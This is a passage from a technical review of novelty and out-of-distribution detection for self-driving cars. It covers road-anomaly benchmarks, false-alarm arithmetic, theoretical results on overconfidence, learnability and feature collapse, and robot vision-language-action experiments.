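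An early density detector applied a normalizing flow to the features of a road-labelling network. It reached 62% average precision on Lost and Found, twice the figure for softmax, but only 0.8% on the obstacle track. Unlike the obstacle track, Lost and Found matches Cityscapes in camera, lighting and region. The unfamiliar roads in the obstacle track most likely looked novel too, so the obstacles no longer stood out, although Shoeb and colleagues do not test this explanation.

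Scores continued to improve in 2026. *Vision-Language Feature Alignment for Road Anomaly Segmentation* (2026) reports an average precision on the anomaly track 6.4 points higher than that of an earlier region-based method. Delić and colleagues report the best results so far on the obstacle track and on OoDIS.

### Unknown objects that get no box

A pixel detector scores every pixel, but an object detector may draw no box around an unknown object, because ordinary training teaches it to treat everything without a label as background. Many add-on novelty scores apply only to boxes the detector has already drawn, so they cannot recover the objects it missed.

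Ilyas and colleagues tested detectors on the 557 objects in the obstacle track. Their ordinary detector, which had never trained on outliers, found 142, even though they counted boxes with any label. VOS, an established method that creates artificial outliers in the feature space, found 16. After they trained the ordinary detector to draw boxes around painted-in objects, it found 474.

The improved detector also drew 471 false boxes, more than one per image. On the anomaly track, it found slightly fewer objects than the ordinary detector (419 against 445) but drew far fewer false boxes (1,222 against 6,772). With other base networks, the same training method reached an average precision of 58% for boxes on the obstacle track, against 49% for the strongest earlier method. Three detectors that Nekrasov and colleagues had tested in 2024 averaged 11% or less across OoDIS.

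Small objects are the hardest to detect. When Nekrasov and colleagues measured how well detectors outlined separate objects, the best one had an average precision of 34% on medium-sized objects and 9% on those smaller than 1,000 pixels. In an image from a camera with a focal length of 2,200 pixels, a box half a metre across covers about 1,000 pixels when it is 35 metres away. A car at 65 mph travels that distance in 1.2 seconds, so by the time an obstacle appears large enough to detect easily, the car may be too close to stop.

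Detectors initially scored lower on lidar scans than on camera images. *Neural Distribution Prior for LiDAR Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Li, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) shows an ordinary lidar network labelling an armchair on the road as road. On the STU test set, the best earlier method in the paper's comparison had an average precision of 5%, and RbA, which does well on camera images, had 0.8%. Li and colleagues' method reached 61%. They trained their network on scans in which they had raised patches of road to form bumps, and corrected for road and buildings supplying most lidar points.

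Their score for finding and outlining whole objects was much lower, at 25%. Comparing lidar papers also requires checking their definitions. Kösel and colleagues set the threshold to keep 95% of known objects and report the share of unknown objects mistaken for known ones. They also call this FPR95, but it is the reverse of the measure used for road images.

WayPOP is the hardest of the camera tests. On individual images, the best method scored 35% for finding and outlining unknown objects. Four of the five models that searched for objects matching a phrase scored 1% or less. The fifth scored 31%, but its score varied substantially with the wording. Mohan and colleagues also tested whether a detector could keep track of an unknown object as the car moved, which Uber's software failed to do in Tempe. The best score was 26 out of 100. A leading tracker scored only 62 even when given perfect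 outlines, so better detection alone would not solve the problem.

### What happens outside the road area

Several benchmarks ignore everything outside the road, which inflates detectors' scores. De Martino and colleagues tested a version of PixOOD on Lost and Found. Its average precision was 87% on the road area but 0.2% on the full image, and its FPR95 rose from 1.8% to 70%. The network and the obstacles were the same, so the additional false alarms came from buildings, vegetation and other surroundings.

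The second result may somewhat understate performance. According to Zhao and colleagues, Lost and Found has no labels for buildings and roadside structures, so a correct alarm about a strange object on the pavement would count as false. But such objects cannot plausibly fill most of the image.

A car could restrict the detector to the road, as the benchmarks do, which would remove many false alarms, but it would then get no warning of a deer beside the road. It would also depend on another network to find the road, and that network could fail in the same unfamiliar scene. If the network left an armchair on the road out of the road area, the detector would miss it.

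Speed also limits the choice of detector. On a small computer suitable for a vehicle, the original PixOOD code processed about four frames a second, even with a smaller encoder and images reduced to 640 pixels across. De Martino and colleagues raised the rate to as many as 75. But their Lost and Found scores come from images 2,048 pixels across, and shrinking those to 640 would reduce an obstacle of 1,000 pixels to about 100.

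### From false-alarm rates to alarms per hour

At ten frames a second, a car processes 36,000 frames an hour. A detector that wrongly flags 5% of them raises 1,800 false alarms an hour, or one every two seconds. Suppose the car meets a novel scene once in ten hours and has it in view for three seconds. If the detector catches 95% of those frames, then over those ten hours it flags about 28 novel frames and 18,000 ordinary ones, so about one flagged frame in 630 is novel. To raise no more than one false alarm an hour, it would have to wrongly flag less than 0.003% of frames. When a system raises too many false alarms, developers may delay its braking, as Uber did by one second.

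Published false-positive rates for road images count pixels, which makes them hard to convert into a number of false alarms. RbA's rate on the obstacle track, for example, is 0.08%. If road covers 30% of a 1,920 by 1,080 pixel image, the detector wrongly flags about 500 road pixels per frame on average. The same average could come from one small blob in every frame, which would mean a constant alarm, or from a patch of 50,000 pixels in one frame out of a hundred, which would mean 360 flagged frames an hour at 10 frames per second.

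On a set of street videos, a detector by Varghese and colleagues had a pixel-level average precision of 93% and an FPR95 of 0.2%, close to the best published results. Its F1 for whole objects was only 3%, because it also flagged the car's own bonnet and many small specks. Removing the specks raised F1 to 23%, and the depth check raised it to 34%. The pixel scores did not change, because they were computed from the map before this cleanup. SegmentMeIfYouCan removes predicted regions smaller than 50 pixels before scoring objects, which keeps some of these specks from lowering the score but may also discard detections of small, distant obstacles.

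Successive frames are also very similar, so a manhole cover that triggers the detector will probably do so for as long as it is in view. The 1,800 flagged frames might then come from 60 manhole covers, each in view for three seconds. One false alarm a minute is still too many if the car brakes hard each time, but perhaps tolerable if it only slows slightly.

Because consecutive frames are similar, waiting for several flagged frames in a row is less effective at removing false alarms. If errors were independent, requiring three in a row would cut 1,800 false alarms an hour to about four or five. If the alarms came from 60 manhole covers, each flagged in many consecutive frames, it would remove almost none. Waiting would still filter out brief flickers, but it would delay the response by 0.2 seconds, during which a car at 65 mph travels nearly six metres. Missed detections also persist across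 frames, so a detector that catches 95% of obstacle frames may miss one obstacle in twenty from first sight to impact.

A working car also needs a fixed threshold for flagging unknown objects, but SegmentMeIfYouCan chooses the threshold for its object scores using the correct labels, which a car does not have. When Mohan and colleagues varied two settings of RbA on their validation images, its score for unknown objects ranged from 19% to 23%. That range is modest, but they could use labelled unknown objects to find the best setting.

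### Which novel scenes the benchmarks leave out

Nearly all these results concern unknown objects rather than unfamiliar arrangements of known ones, and the scoring can penalize a detector that flags such arrangements. The pickup that a tow truck was pulling backwards belongs to a known class, so a benchmark that follows the Cityscapes labels would treat its pixels as ordinary and count an alarm as false. Shoeb and colleagues separate unusual examples of known classes from unknown classes, and their survey covers the unknown classes.

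The obstacle track includes night and snow, but only the obstacle counts as novel, so a detector scores best if it does not flag the snow. Some recent detectors are designed to work this way. Delić and colleagues give the lowest novelty score in the image to everything SAM 3 labels as road, pavement, terrain, vegetation or sky. This removes many false alarms, but a road covered in volcanic ash would also get the lowest score if SAM 3 labelled it as road. Varghese and colleagues' depth check could also discard a flooded lane, because water is flat.

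Separate tests cover conditions such as weather, usually by giving each whole image one score. A benchmark presented at a software-testing conference in April 2026 compared nine detectors on real and simulated driving images. The images were altered with three kinds of artificial weather and four kinds of adversarial attack, meaning small changes calculated to mislead a network. Detectors based on distance in feature space did best overall, with density methods close behind. Reconstruction methods were less consistent. Distance methods did much worse on small obstacles, perhaps because a box on the road changes far less of the image than weather does.

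*Benchmarking Vision Foundation Models for Input Monitoring in Autonomous Driving* (Keser, Orhan and colleagues, 2025) tested for unfamiliar objects and changed conditions together. Features from pretrained models clearly outperformed the older methods tested. A score for the whole image is useful for decisions such as slowing down in fog, but not for choosing which way to steer.

None of these benchmarks measures how the vehicle responds to a detection. Shoeb and colleagues found little research on how a detector's output affects planning, and note that an animal on the road calls for a different manoeuvre from lost cargo. A detector gets the same credit for flagging an empty cardboard box as an engine block of the same size, although braking hard for the box could cause a crash that driving over it would avoid.

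## What mathematical results say about noticing novelty and keeping unused information

A benchmark tests a detector only on the unknown objects the benchmark's makers chose, while a theorem can cover every possible input, including scenes nobody has photographed. But a theorem applies only where its assumptions hold, and camera images do not meet the assumptions of some of the best-known results on novelty. These results concern whether a network reacts to a novel scene, and whether anything in training favors keeping information the task did not require.

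### Confidence that grows with distance

Many vision networks consist largely of ReLU units, which pass positive numbers on unchanged and replace negative ones with zero. Such a network divides the space of possible inputs into a finite number of regions, and within each region, each logit is a linear function of the input.

Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, proved that this structure produces near-certainty far from anything in the training set. Multiplying all the numbers in almost any input by a steadily growing factor moves the input outwards in a straight line until it enters a region it never leaves. There, each logit changes at its own constant rate, so the gaps between the logits keep growing. Softmax depends only on those gaps, so the top probability approaches 1.

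For example, if a classifier has two classes with logits 2x and x, the top probability is 1 / (1 + e^(−x)). This rises from 0.73 at x = 1 to 0.99995 at x = 10, even though the larger input is no better an example of the class.

The theorem needs one weak condition, that no two classes share the same linear weights in the outer region. Dividing the logits by a temperature does not help, because at a temperature of 10 the same confidence appears at x = 100. By contrast, Hein and colleagues proved that radial basis function networks, whose units respond less the farther an input lies from stored examples, give the classes nearly equal probabilities far from the data.

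The overconfidence therefore comes from the architecture, and changing the architecture can remove it. *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* (2023) proves that adding a suitable extra class prevents arbitrarily high confidence. In the example above, an extra logit of x² would exceed 2x for any x above 2.

Hein and colleagues point out that the theorem does not directly apply to images, because pixel values have a maximum and a camera frame therefore cannot get brighter without limit.

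### Drift towards a constant guess

*Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably* (Kang, Setlur and colleagues, 2023) reports experiments on eight datasets of images and text in which networks' outputs usually moved towards one constant value as inputs became less like the training data. That value was close to the best guess a network could make without looking at the input, which for a classifier is the share of each class in the training set.

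The drift in a network's output on novel inputs has been traced to the size of its features. The weights in a trained network respond strongly to a few directions that matter for the training examples. Novel inputs tend to produce features that lie partly outside those directions, so the signal weakens from layer to layer until the output depends mainly on the constants that each layer adds.

Kang and colleagues also analyzed a simplified case, a deep ReLU network that separates two classes of inputs of limited size. They proved that each layer of such a network passes on a strong signal only from a very narrow set of directions. The evidence that novel inputs miss those directions comes from the experiments, not the proof.

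The two results are compatible, as the example with two logits shows if x is the strength of the features instead of the size of the input. Hein and colleagues increase x without limit, which raises confidence. In most of the experiments by Kang and colleagues, x shrinks, and in the example the top probability is only 0.52 when x = 0.1.

Camera frames have a limited range, so the drift is the better guide for driving, but it is an average tendency with exceptions. Adversarial images produced stronger features than ordinary ones. In a network that estimated age from photographs of faces, speckled noise also produced stronger features. The age estimates rose with the noise, perhaps because the network had learned to treat rough texture as wrinkles. An unfamiliar object that shares a strong feature with a known class could get a confident label in the same way.

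Whether the constant guess is safe depends on what the network predicts. Kang and colleagues trained a network to predict rewards of +1 for a correct label, −4 for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining. With ten equally common classes, a blind guess earns 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × (−4) = −3.5 on average, so abstaining is the best constant choice. The network abstained more often as the images became noisier, while an ordinary classifier not trained to abstain almost never abstained.

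The same reasoning applies to a network that imitates human steering by minimising squared error. Its best constant prediction is the average steering angle in the recordings, which is close to straight ahead. If the network's output moved towards that average when an armchair was in the lane, the car would hit the armchair.

### When familiar examples are enough to learn detection

A detector usually has to learn from familiar examples alone. In *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?* (2022), Fang, Li and colleagues asked when that can work. They call detection learnable if some algorithm, given enough familiar examples, gets as close as desired to the lowest error any detector of its type could achieve. The algorithm must do this for every kind of novelty under consideration and for any share α of novel inputs.

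They proved that learnability requires the following condition, where R_in is a detector's error rate on familiar inputs and R_out its error rate on novel ones:

min [(1 − α) R_in + α R_out] = (1 − α) min R_in + α min R_out

On the left, a single detector has to do well on both kinds of input, while on the right a different detector may handle each. The two sides are equal only if one detector can be the best on both.

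The condition fails when familiar and novel frames can look identical. Suppose 10% of familiar frames show a dark patch of repaired tarmac, and half of novel frames show a dark object that looks identical to it. Accepting every frame gives no errors on familiar frames, and flagging every frame gives none on novel ones, so the right side of the condition is zero. But a single detector must either accept the dark shape or flag it, and it makes errors either way. If 1% of frames are novel, accepting the shape causes errors on 0.5% of all frames and flagging it causes errors on 9.9%. If half the frames are novel, accepting it causes errors on 25% and flagging it on 5%. The better choice depends on how common novel frames are, which cannot be determined from familiar examples.

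Detection is therefore not learnable if novel inputs can look like anything. It can be impossible even when familiar and novel inputs never overlap, because a novel input could lie between any two familiar examples. For standard fully connected networks, Fang and colleagues proved that detection without overlap is learnable only if the number of possible inputs is finite. Digital images meet this condition, but the number of possible frames at the resolution described earlier has about 15 million digits, so the guarantee has no practical use.

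In a later paper, Fang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, proved similar impossibility results for AUROC, so changing the measure does not avoid the problem. Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, are more hopeful. They looked for additional assumptions that make detection learnable:

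| Assumption about familiar and novel inputs | Is detection learnable? |
|---|---|
| None | No |
| They never overlap | Not in general |
| A gap wider than a known distance separates them | Yes |
| They never overlap, and the density of one of them varies smoothly | Yes |
| They never overlap, and anything between two familiar inputs is also familiar | Not in general, but yes if the familiar inputs also have a probability density |

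A positive result means that the detector eventually succeeds, although it may be impossible to know in advance how many examples it needs. When a known gap separates familiar inputs from novel ones, the procedure amounts to accepting any input within that distance of a training example and flagging the rest. The nearest-neighbour detectors that researchers already use work in a similar way, which helps explain why they often succeed despite the impossibility theorems.

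Finding a space in which the gap exists is difficult. Raw images don't have this gap, because a small armchair far down the road changes so few pixels that the frame is closer to the same frame without the armchair than two ordinary frames are to each other. The gap must therefore come from a network's features, which depend on what the network learned.

### Does a classifier measure the right thing?

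Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that detectors built on classifiers have a more basic fault: they don't measure the probability that an input came from a different distribution. Instead, they measure either how far the input's features lie from those of the training examples or how uncertain the classifier is about the label.

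A network trained to separate cars from lorries need not learn what distinguishes either from a dog. Li and colleagues trained a network on aeroplanes, cats and trucks and showed it dogs. Its features for the dogs overlapped almost entirely with those for the cats, and the Mahalanobis distance separated familiar from novel images with an AUROC of 0.54, barely better than chance.

Even when the features differ, it may be unclear which ones a detector should use. Restricting the Mahalanobis distance to the most informative directions raised its AUROC by more than ten percentage points on average. But choosing those directions required examples of the novel images, and the best directions for one set of novel images made detection worse on others.

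A classifier's uncertainty is an unreliable sign that an image is novel. A familiar photograph that shows several known objects makes a classifier uncertain, while classifiers labeled pictures of striped textures, which belonged to none of their classes, as confidently as ordinary photographs. Across 14 networks, uncertainty thresholds that accepted 95% of familiar images also accepted more than 60% of novel ones on average.

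Li and colleagues then examined the usual remedies:

- **Combining several networks** measures how much they disagree. With more familiar data the networks agree more, although novel objects have not become any less likely.
- **Adding an "other" class** works if the examples of "other" resemble what arrives later. A network that learned keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as "other", could flag bottles and cans but not hamsters and mice.
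- **Training on artificial outliers** improved most tests with new classes. It also lowered accuracy on known classes under changed conditions by more than 10%.
- **Larger networks** learn more features. On a difficult set of unfamiliar classes, the largest one they tested still had an error of over 5% that they attribute to features too similar to tell apart.

They estimated that last figure with a linear classifier trained on both familiar and novel features, and they treat its performance as the best any detector could achieve. A more flexible classifier might separate the features better, so calling the error "irreducible" is a little too strong.

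Modelling the density of familiar data does not solve the problem either. Suppose familiar measurements follow a bell curve centred on 0 and novel ones a bell curve centred on 2, both with a standard deviation of 1. A perfect model of the familiar data flags values far from 0 in either direction and reaches an AUROC of 0.86. A rule that flags only high values reaches 0.92, although it describes the familiar data much less accurately.

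*Falsehoods that ML researchers believe about OOD detection* (Zhang and Wischik) therefore defends the likelihood ratio, which divides an input's density under an assumed model of novel data by its density under the familiar data. The ratio gives the better rule in this example, but it requires a guess about where the novel data will be. If the novel data were centred on −2 instead, the same rule would have an AUROC of 0.08.

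The best reply to Li and colleagues is that a car needs an alarm when its perception is wrong, regardless of which distribution the frame came from. Guérin and colleagues would judge an alarm by this standard. An alarm about a familiar but ambiguous image is then often useful, because the classifier may well be wrong about it, so some of the counterexamples above count as successes. A network that confidently labels a dog as a lorry fails by either standard.

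Li and colleagues make a strong case that no method for detecting novelty is guaranteed to work, and that failures will be most common where novel things resemble known ones. Their argument does not show that these methods are useless. Training with painted-in objects, for example, more than tripled the number of road obstacles that one detector found, though an armchair on tarmac is easier to detect than a dog among cats.

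The distinction between missing information and badly used information matters for monitors. *Decodable but Not Detectable* (Balachandran, 2026) compared ordinary detectors, which are fitted to familiar data, with a reader trained on labelled examples of the novel class. The reader reached AUROCs of 0.87 to 1.00 in 19 settings, and no ordinary detector matched it. The gap varied greatly. For office memos that a document classifier had never trained on, the reader scored 0.99 and the best ordinary detector 0.94. For messages about Apple hardware, the scores were 0.88 and at most 0.60.

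These results suggest that engineers should train a probe for any hazard they can specify in advance, but the results are less useful for hazards nobody has anticipated.

Balachandran also found that a faulty benchmark can make a detector look much worse than it is. One detector first scored 0.33 on the memos because its training data still included them as familiar examples. After Balachandran removed them from training, the detector scored 0.91.

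### How training can remove the evidence

The dogs that looked like cats are a case of feature collapse, in which different inputs have nearly identical internal representations. *Beyond the Class Subspace* (2026) illustrates this with a linear network that computes features z = Ax from an input x. Training makes the matrix A respond to directions that separate the known classes and barely respond to other directions. If a novel input differs from a familiar one by δ in those other directions, then Aδ ≈ 0 and the features hardly change.

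For example, a network that separates cars from lorries by height alone might compute the feature z = 3 × height + 0 × texture. If an armchair on a trailer reaches the height of a car, it gets the same feature value as the car, however different the two look. A nearest-neighbour detector then has no distance between the feature values with which to tell them apart.

Information theory has a precise term for a representation that still contains everything the training task needs. Let x be the input, y the correct output and z the representation. Then z is sufficient for y if

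I(x; y | z) = 0

The symbol I stands for mutual information, the number of bits one quantity provides about another. The condition means that anyone who knows z learns nothing more about the correct output from the original image. The image itself is sufficient, and so is any representation that keeps all of its information. A minimal sufficient representation keeps only the information that every sufficient representation must contain.

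Yang, Kar and colleagues (2025), in *Domain Feature Collapse*, model training as a search for the representation with the lowest value of

L = I(x; z) − β I(z; y)

The first term raises L for every bit that the representation keeps, and the second lowers L for bits that help predict the output, with β setting the balance. They consider a training set from a single domain, such as X-rays, and divide the input into features that determine the class and independent features that mark the domain. Bits about the domain raise L through the first term and don't lower it through the second. They prove that a sufficient representation with the lowest L therefore contains no information about the domain. For example, a network that only classifies X-rays does not need features that distinguish an X-ray from a photograph of a handwritten digit.

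Yang and colleagues acknowledge that real networks do not compress this completely, and their results are consistent with that. A network trained on single domains had an FPR95 of 38.9% on images from other domains and 61.8% on unknown classes from its own domain. If it had discarded all domain information, images from other domains should not have been easier to detect. Still, 38.9% is a poor result for images that people can easily tell apart.

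### Merging states that lead to the same rewards

A car makes a series of decisions, so a useful representation also has to support predictions about what follows. Bisimulation is a rule for deciding which states a system can merge without losing anything of value. Two states s and t are bisimilar if, for every action a, they bring the same immediate reward and the same chance of moving into each group G of bisimilar states:

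R(s, a) = R(t, a) and P(G | s, a) = P(G | t, a)

Graded versions place states closer together the more similar their rewards and futures are.

A bisimulation representation keeps more information than one that is only sufficient for choosing the correct action. A car should stop at a red light whether or not a pedestrian is on the crossing, so a representation trained only to output "stop" may merge the two scenes. Bisimulation compares scenes under every action, including ones a good driver would never take, so it separates these two if running the light would bring a larger penalty with the pedestrian there.

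### The wet lane

A small example shows what both rules can discard. In an invented training set, 20% of lanes have a film of water on them, and the water never affects the car. The right action depends only on the gap to the vehicle ahead. The car should brake if the gap is short and continue if it is long. Wet and dry lanes are equally likely to have a short gap.

A representation that records only the gap is sufficient for choosing an action. Recording whether the lane is wet takes an average of 0.72 bits per frame and does not improve the choice. In a simulator where water changes neither the rewards nor the car's movement, a wet lane and a dry lane with the same gap are bisimilar, so bisimulation also allows them to share a representation.

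Now the car meets a lane under half a metre of water. If its representation treats this lane like any other wet one, the vehicle ahead is far away and the action is to continue. A monitor that reads only the representation cannot help. Write W for whether the lane is wet, X for the frame, Z for the representation and M for the monitor's output. Each depends on W only through the one before it:

W → X → Z → M

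The data-processing inequality states that no step in such a chain can add information about where it began:

I(W; M) ≤ I(W; Z) ≤ I(W; X)

Because Z records only the gap, I(W; Z) and I(W; M) are both zero. The monitor therefore raises an alarm equally often for wet and dry lanes. To catch 95% of the wet ones, it would have to flag 95% of the dry ones. A larger monitor or a better formula would not change this.

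A little information about the water helps a monitor only slightly. Fano's inequality relates missing information to error rates. If wet and dry lanes are equally common and Z contains 0.1 bits about whether a lane is wet, the inequality implies that any monitor that relies on Z will misjudge at least 32% of lanes.

The example is deliberately strict, and real networks can avoid the merger in several ways. Drivers brake earlier on wet roads, so representing water can help a network imitate them. The network may also represent the dark skies and slow traffic that accompany floods. Sufficiency allows the merger without requiring it, and most networks keep more information than the minimum.

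Training also constrains a network only on the inputs in its training data. If deep brown water never appeared there, it might happen to change the network's features a great deal, or not at all. The theory doesn't predict which, so engineers have to test the network.

The inequality applies only to a monitor whose sole input is Z. A monitor that uses the camera image, an earlier layer or a rain gauge may still detect the water. If a flood monitor fails, it therefore makes sense to check its inputs before trying to improve how it processes them.

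A monitor that checks whether the representation supports the output could also miss the flood. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (2026) proposes discarding an aircraft's prediction if the internal representation lacks the features the output relies on. This test makes sense for an image in which the network has failed to find the runway. In the flooded lane, however, the output relies on the gap, which the network has represented correctly.

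### When a robust agent must know more

A theorem in *Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) supports the opposite view, that a capable system has to know about things that make no difference today. The theorem concerns an agent that observes part of its surroundings, makes a decision and receives a reward, or utility. A causal model of those surroundings is a graph showing which variables affect which, together with the probability of each variable given its direct causes.

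The theorem has three main assumptions:

- The decision affects the reward directly and does not change the surrounding variables on which the reward depends.
- No single policy is best under every possible change to the surroundings.
- The agent finds the best policy for every change in a large set, which includes resetting individual variables and mixing such changes with any probabilities.

Under these assumptions, for almost all such tasks, the agent's policies determine the graph and the probabilities of every variable that affects the reward. If the agent is only nearly optimal, its policies determine an approximate model, which becomes more accurate as the agent's losses shrink. The result holds for any architecture and training method.

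The proof works by finding the point at which the agent changes its decision. Say that driving on earns 1 on a dry lane and −9 on a flooded one, while stopping earns 0. Driving on and stopping are then equally good when the chance of a flood is exactly 10%. Let p be the natural chance of a flood, which an outside observer does not know. The observer considers changes that flood the lane with probability q and otherwise leave it alone, so the total chance is q + (1 − q)p. If the agent switches from driving to stopping at q = 0.082, the observer can solve

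0.082 + 0.918p = 0.1

and finds that p is about 0.02. The agent could not have switched at the right point unless its policies reflected that number. Repeating the procedure after fixing another variable, such as rain, shows how p depends on it. With enough of these tests, the observer can reconstruct the whole model.

This is consistent with the wet-lane example, where the network is optimal for training conditions in which water has no effect. An agent that also does well when floods are deep must stop for some wet lanes and not for dry ones. If it learns about the water only through its camera, its representation must distinguish those wet lanes from dry ones. The example network's representation merges them, so it is insufficient once deep floods are included.

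An agent therefore needs to keep information it has no present use for if that information would affect its best decision under some change it has to handle. The theorem gives no reason to keep anything else. For example, if the colour of a shopfront never affects the reward under any of those changes, a robust agent can discard it.

The theorem also starts from an agent that is already robust. It does not show that training on ordinary roads will produce one, and no real car handles every change the proof requires. Its first assumption fits driving poorly, because braking or turning changes what the car encounters next. *General agents contain world models* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion for agents that pursue goals over several steps. It also proves that an agent concerned only with the next step can act optimally without learning how its actions change the world.

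### What it costs to keep everything

Keeping the whole image would avoid the problem of the wet lane, but a frame of 6.3 million numbers, each with 256 possible values, can hold about 50 million bits. If a network passed all of them on, later layers would still have to find the cyclist. In a representation of fixed size, detail about shopfronts takes up space that could have held detail about a small object far down the road.

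Additional features also make novelty harder for a monitor to detect. If features vary independently with a standard deviation of 1, and water shifts one of them by 4, the squared distance from the average frame rises by 16. With ten features, the squared distance of ordinary frames has a standard deviation of about 4.5, so the water stands out clearly. With 1,000 features, the standard deviation is about 45, and the increase is hard to distinguish from ordinary variation. Li and colleagues measured this same difficulty when they removed uninformative directions.

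Keeping unused information can also harm the driving network. If most of the wet lanes in a small training set happened to come before left turns, a network that represents water might learn to steer left in the rain. A network that discarded information about the water would not make this mistake. Li and colleagues add that designers deliberately make networks insensitive to changes such as noise or a different style of image, so that the networks keep working when those changes occur. A network made insensitive to fog so that it can find the lane is therefore bad at measuring fog.

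Using separate representations reduces the conflict. Yang and colleagues used an unchanged, general pretrained encoder only to check whether an image came from the right domain, while a second network, trained on the task, looked for unknown classes within that domain. The general encoder alone had an FPR95 of 0.9% on images from other domains but 79.7% on unknown classes from the same domain, so neither network could replace the other. A car with both kinds of network could discard information about water from its driving features and still detect water with the general encoder. Its driving network would still have no learned response to deep water, so engineers would have to decide what the car does when it detects some.

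## What robot experiments show about seeing without being able to act

A network trained only on recorded driving may never learn to represent deep water. Vision-language-action models (VLAs), by contrast, learn visual features from a vast range of pictures, most of them unrelated to robots, before they are trained on movement. Researchers can therefore test whether a robot recognises objects it never learned to handle, and whether learning to move damages that recognition.

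### How a VLA is built

Engineers start with a pretrained vision-language model such as PaliGemma and train it further on robot demonstrations. Each demonstration contains camera images, an instruction such as "put the carrot on the plate", and the arm's movements. Seven numbers usually describe each movement: three for the change in the gripper's position, three for its rotation and one for whether it is open or closed.

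A language model outputs tokens, which are pieces of text, so it needs a way to express the numbers that specify a robot's movements. OpenVLA, a widely used open model, divides the range of each number into intervals and assigns each interval to a token that ordinary text rarely uses. The π0 model, from the company Physical Intelligence, has a second network called an action expert, which starts from random numbers and adjusts them in several steps until they describe a short sequence of movements.

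The original vision-language model still exists after this training, so researchers can show it a scene in which the robot failed and ask what is there. They can also compare its features with those of the vision-language-action model (VLA). The robot's movements also help show what went wrong, since dropping the right object is a different failure from reaching for the wrong one.

### Fifty tasks that score intention and success separately

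Fang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *From Intention to Execution*, used that last difference to build INT-ACT, a set of 50 simulated tasks in which an arm puts one object on another. They judged novelty against BridgeV2, a large collection of robot demonstrations. Besides the familiar tasks, INT-ACT has three groups of changes:

- **Objects.** The object to pick up, its destination or both are absent from BridgeV2, or two familiar objects form a new pair, such as a carrot on a sponge.
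- **Language.** The instruction uses an unusual verb, adds a "don't" about an irrelevant object, or describes the object by its appearance.
- **Vision and language together.** The scene contains distracting objects, the instruction requires general knowledge, or both.

Each model attempted every task in 24 arrangements, three times each. Intention counts as correct if the gripper comes within a small radius of the right object at any moment. Separate scores record whether it grasps that object and whether it completes the task. The table gives intention and success for three VLAs:

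| Change | π0, trained on BridgeV2 only | Magma | SpatialVLA |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (familiar tasks) | 100% / 68% | 97% / 29% | 100% / 40% |
| New object to pick up | 91% / 66% | 97% / 25% | 100% / 29% |
| New destination | 99% / 44% | 90% / 28% | 43% / 7% |
| Both new | 91% / 76% | 94% / 23% | 18% / 3% |
| New pairing | 99% / 61% | 83% / 21% | 94% / 21% |
| Unusual verb | 99% / 58% | 91% / 27% | 52% / 29% |
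| Negation | 80% / 39% | 79% / 14% | 72% / 23% |
| Described by appearance | 99% / 62% | 92% / 25% | 71% / 40% |
| Distracting objects | 85% / 25% | 84% / 18% | 62% / 19% |
| General knowledge | 94% / 41% | 87% / 18% | 91% / 23% |
| General knowledge and distraction | 55% / 15% | 56% / 13% | 51% / 8% |

Fang and colleagues call the difference the intention-action gap and report intention rates of 80% to 100% for most VLAs. π0 and Magma fall in that range in most rows, but SpatialVLA does not, and no model reached 60% in the last row. Octo, a robot policy that is not built from a vision-language model, averaged at most 42% on intention and 2.4% on success. Pretraining therefore seems to help an arm choose the right object, although Octo is also a far smaller network.

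Novelty explains only part of the gap between reaching for the right object and completing the task. Magma went to the right object in 97% of familiar tasks but completed only 29% of them. π0's success rate hardly changed when the object to pick up was new. Grasping depended more on the particular object than on whether it was in the training data. A drinks can, which is absent from BridgeV2, was generally easier to grasp than a carrot, which is common there.

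The destination also affected the grasp, which is harder to explain. Changing only where the object had to go altered the grasp rate by as much as 40%, although the arm could have picked the object up in the same way. In a single end-to-end network, an unfamiliar object in one part of the scene can evidently disturb a movement in another part.

### How much recognition an approach proves

The intention score can overstate how well an arm recognises objects. The familiar scenes contained only the object to move and its destination, so an arm that always went to the small loose object would score well without recognising it.

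*LangForce* (2026) reports that a robot policy trained without any instructions completed 44.6% of attempts on 24 simulated tasks, compared with 47.8% for a policy that received them. The test scenes resembled the training scenes so closely that the policy could usually infer the task from the image alone.

Scenes with several possible targets are a better test. When INT-ACT called the carrot a rabbit's favourite vegetable and placed a toy rabbit nearby, attempts on the wrong object rose sharply. An orange next to a box of orange juice misled every model.

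In *Encoded but Not in Control*, Jiang, Cao and colleagues (2026) kept familiar scenes unchanged but asked for a different visible object. In simulation, π0.5, a successor to π0, went for the scene's usual target in 86.5% of trials and for the requested object in 13%. Three other policies went for the requested object in less than 2%. On real robots, π0.5 did so in 11% of trials and GR00T N1.7 in 4%. *LangGap* (2026) found the same weakness in π0.5, which failed all 260 attempts when the instruction named a new destination.

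Jiang and colleagues also trained probes on the features of the instruction, and these identified the requested object almost perfectly. This rules out that the policies had lost the request. But the instruction named the object, so the probes do not show that the policies had found it in the picture.

### What training on actions does to visual features

If a vision-language-action model (VLA) cannot find an object, robot training may have damaged its perception. *Don't Blind Your VLA* (Kachaev, Kolosov and colleagues, 2025) tests OpenVLA for such damage.

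Attention maps show how strongly a network draws on each patch of an image. The maps of Qwen2.5-VL, an ordinary vision-language model, concentrated on the object named in the question, while those of OpenVLA, a robot-control model, spread over the background and other objects. This suggests that robot training makes attention less focused, but OpenVLA was not built from Qwen2.5-VL, so the training may not account for the whole difference.

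Kachaev and colleagues next compared OpenVLA with Prismatic, the model it was built from. They asked both models about photographs of cups, bottles and knives and plotted each model's features for the object's name in two dimensions. Prismatic's features formed three separate groups, while OpenVLA's overlapped heavily. The researchers describe this as a collapse of the representation. But a two-dimensional plot can hide differences that exist in the full features, so it does not measure how much information was lost.

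A linear classifier trained on OpenVLA's visual features to recognise 100 classes of photographs scored 79.9% with the model as released and 77.5% after the model was trained further on 1,400 robot demonstrations. The 2.4-point drop is small, but it excludes any damage from the extensive robot training the model had already been through before release.

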